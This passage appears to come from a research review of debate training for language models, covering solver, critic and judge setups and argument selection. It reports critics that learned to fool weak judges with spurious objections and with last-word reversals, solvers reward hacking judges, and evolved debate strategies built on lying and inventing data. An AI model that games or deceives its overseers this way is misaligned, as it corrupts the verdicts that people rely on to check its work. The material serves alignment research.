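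The critic could therefore recognise errors but had difficulty turning this ability into correct verdicts. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment. The second explanation would fit Zahraei and colleagues' finding that models often score an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

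The judge's task may add to the difficulty. The judge has to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a flawed solution can still reach the right number. Even if the critic shows that a step is invalid, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is wrong, and a weak judge often can't. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, the judge only has to settle one small claim at the end.

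### When the critic fools the judge and accuracy still rises

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic to argue about mathematics before a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. This got worse during training, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with two critiques, the critic sometimes began by saying that the solution looked right, then argued that it was wrong in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

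A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse, because the incentive to be correct depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a correct answer has an advantage of 30 percentage points. If a harsh critic pushes these rates down to 40% and 5%, the judge rejects most correct answers, but the advantage grows to 35 points. The advantage disappears when the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. A judge that rejects almost everything comes close to this, which is probably what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

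A developer could therefore tolerate a fair amount of judge hacking by the critic if they only want a better solver, but not if they also want to use the verdicts, for instance to decide which answers to release.

DeepMind's researchers think the studies differed because Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy. Their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of them and judge the solutions well. Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which DeepMind's researchers think was meant to leave room for improvement. A critic with little left to learn about finding errors can raise its reward mainly by manipulating the judge. DeepMind used harder problems, on which both roles still had much to learn.

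This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty. The studies also used different models and judges, and DeepMind limited its critic to 150 words. Since that critic dominated the game when it could write at length, the word limit may explain at least as much of the difference in results as the harder problems do.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and it can be hard to tell which part of a debate helped. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by sampling many arguments and selecting the winners, without changing the model's weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, about 52,500 texts in all. A weaker open model judged the results.

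The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side picked its best argument from a small random sample. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the solution of rank k wins in a sample of n is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that nothing in the sample ranks above k, and the second is the chance that everything ranks below it. The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected with a sample of one and an 18% chance with a sample of ten. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because its best critique is the one that leaves the solver with the lowest score. The researchers could therefore increase the pressure on either side separately.

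Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems while raising the judge's approval. The same method raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, so a weak judge can still be a useful guide on some tasks. Adding a critic reduced the damage from hacking on the programming problems and on formal mathematical proofs. Adding a reply from the solver helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

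Picking the critic's best critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. An ordinary critic that only followed instructions brought nearly all the benefit. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. DeepMind's researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

The amount of optimization pressure could explain the difference. Picking the best of ten solutions selects from what the model would have written anyway. Over a long training run, a solver can discover tricks it would almost never have produced at the start and apply them to every problem. A fixed judge and a fixed critic together act as one larger fixed grader, which has its own weaknesses for the solver to find. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that training would spread across problems, and that critic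 selection might help once the solver starts exploiting the ordinary critic.

The experiment also had too little data to rule out a small benefit. The main results come from 28 problems, most of them chosen because the model often failed them. To save money, the researchers switched off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics therefore sometimes raised several mistaken objections before finding a real one, by which point the judge had reason to distrust them.

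### Strategies evolved for persuasion and for truth

Learning to persuade may still teach a model something more general than learning the right answers does. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by evolving the instructions given to debaters. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, now long superseded, played every role.

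The experiment began with 35 short strategies in seven groups, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in a tournament, the worse half of each group was removed, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. One group served as a control and lost its better half instead. In one version of the experiment, a strategy scored by winning debates, whichever answer it defended. In the other, two strategies scored as a team when the judge picked the correct answer.

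The researchers measured how far judges' accuracy fell from the questions used for selection to new questions. The table shows the drop for strategies evolved for truth minus the drop for those evolved for persuasion, in percentage points.

| Questions used for selection | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.9 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.9 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
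| 100 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 3.2 |

Selection for persuasion led to the smaller drop in accuracy on new questions in ten of the twelve comparisons, and Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade fosters reasoning that transfers better. Luck is a simpler explanation. If a team survives because the judge got three particular questions right, some of that success was chance, and accuracy should fall on new questions. Selection for persuasion doesn't use accuracy, so it doesn't favor teams whose accuracy was lucky. This would also explain why the advantage is largest with three questions and mostly small with 100. Accuracy on new questions is a better test than the size of the drop, and the persuasive strategies often matched or beat the others on it, even though selecting for persuasion requires no answer key.

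DeepMind's experiment gives another reason not to value good transfer for its own sake. Policies trained on the judge's verdicts kept more of their reward on new problems than policies trained on the answer key, and the difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a trick that fools the judge on one problem would also work on others, and policies could learn to exploit the judge from a small number of examples.

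The evolved strategies showed some signs of this. In one run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality group led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception group overtook it in the last two. By then, its instructions had changed from "You lie" and "You invent data" to long ones about claiming unrivalled expertise and overwhelming support. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deceptive strategies.
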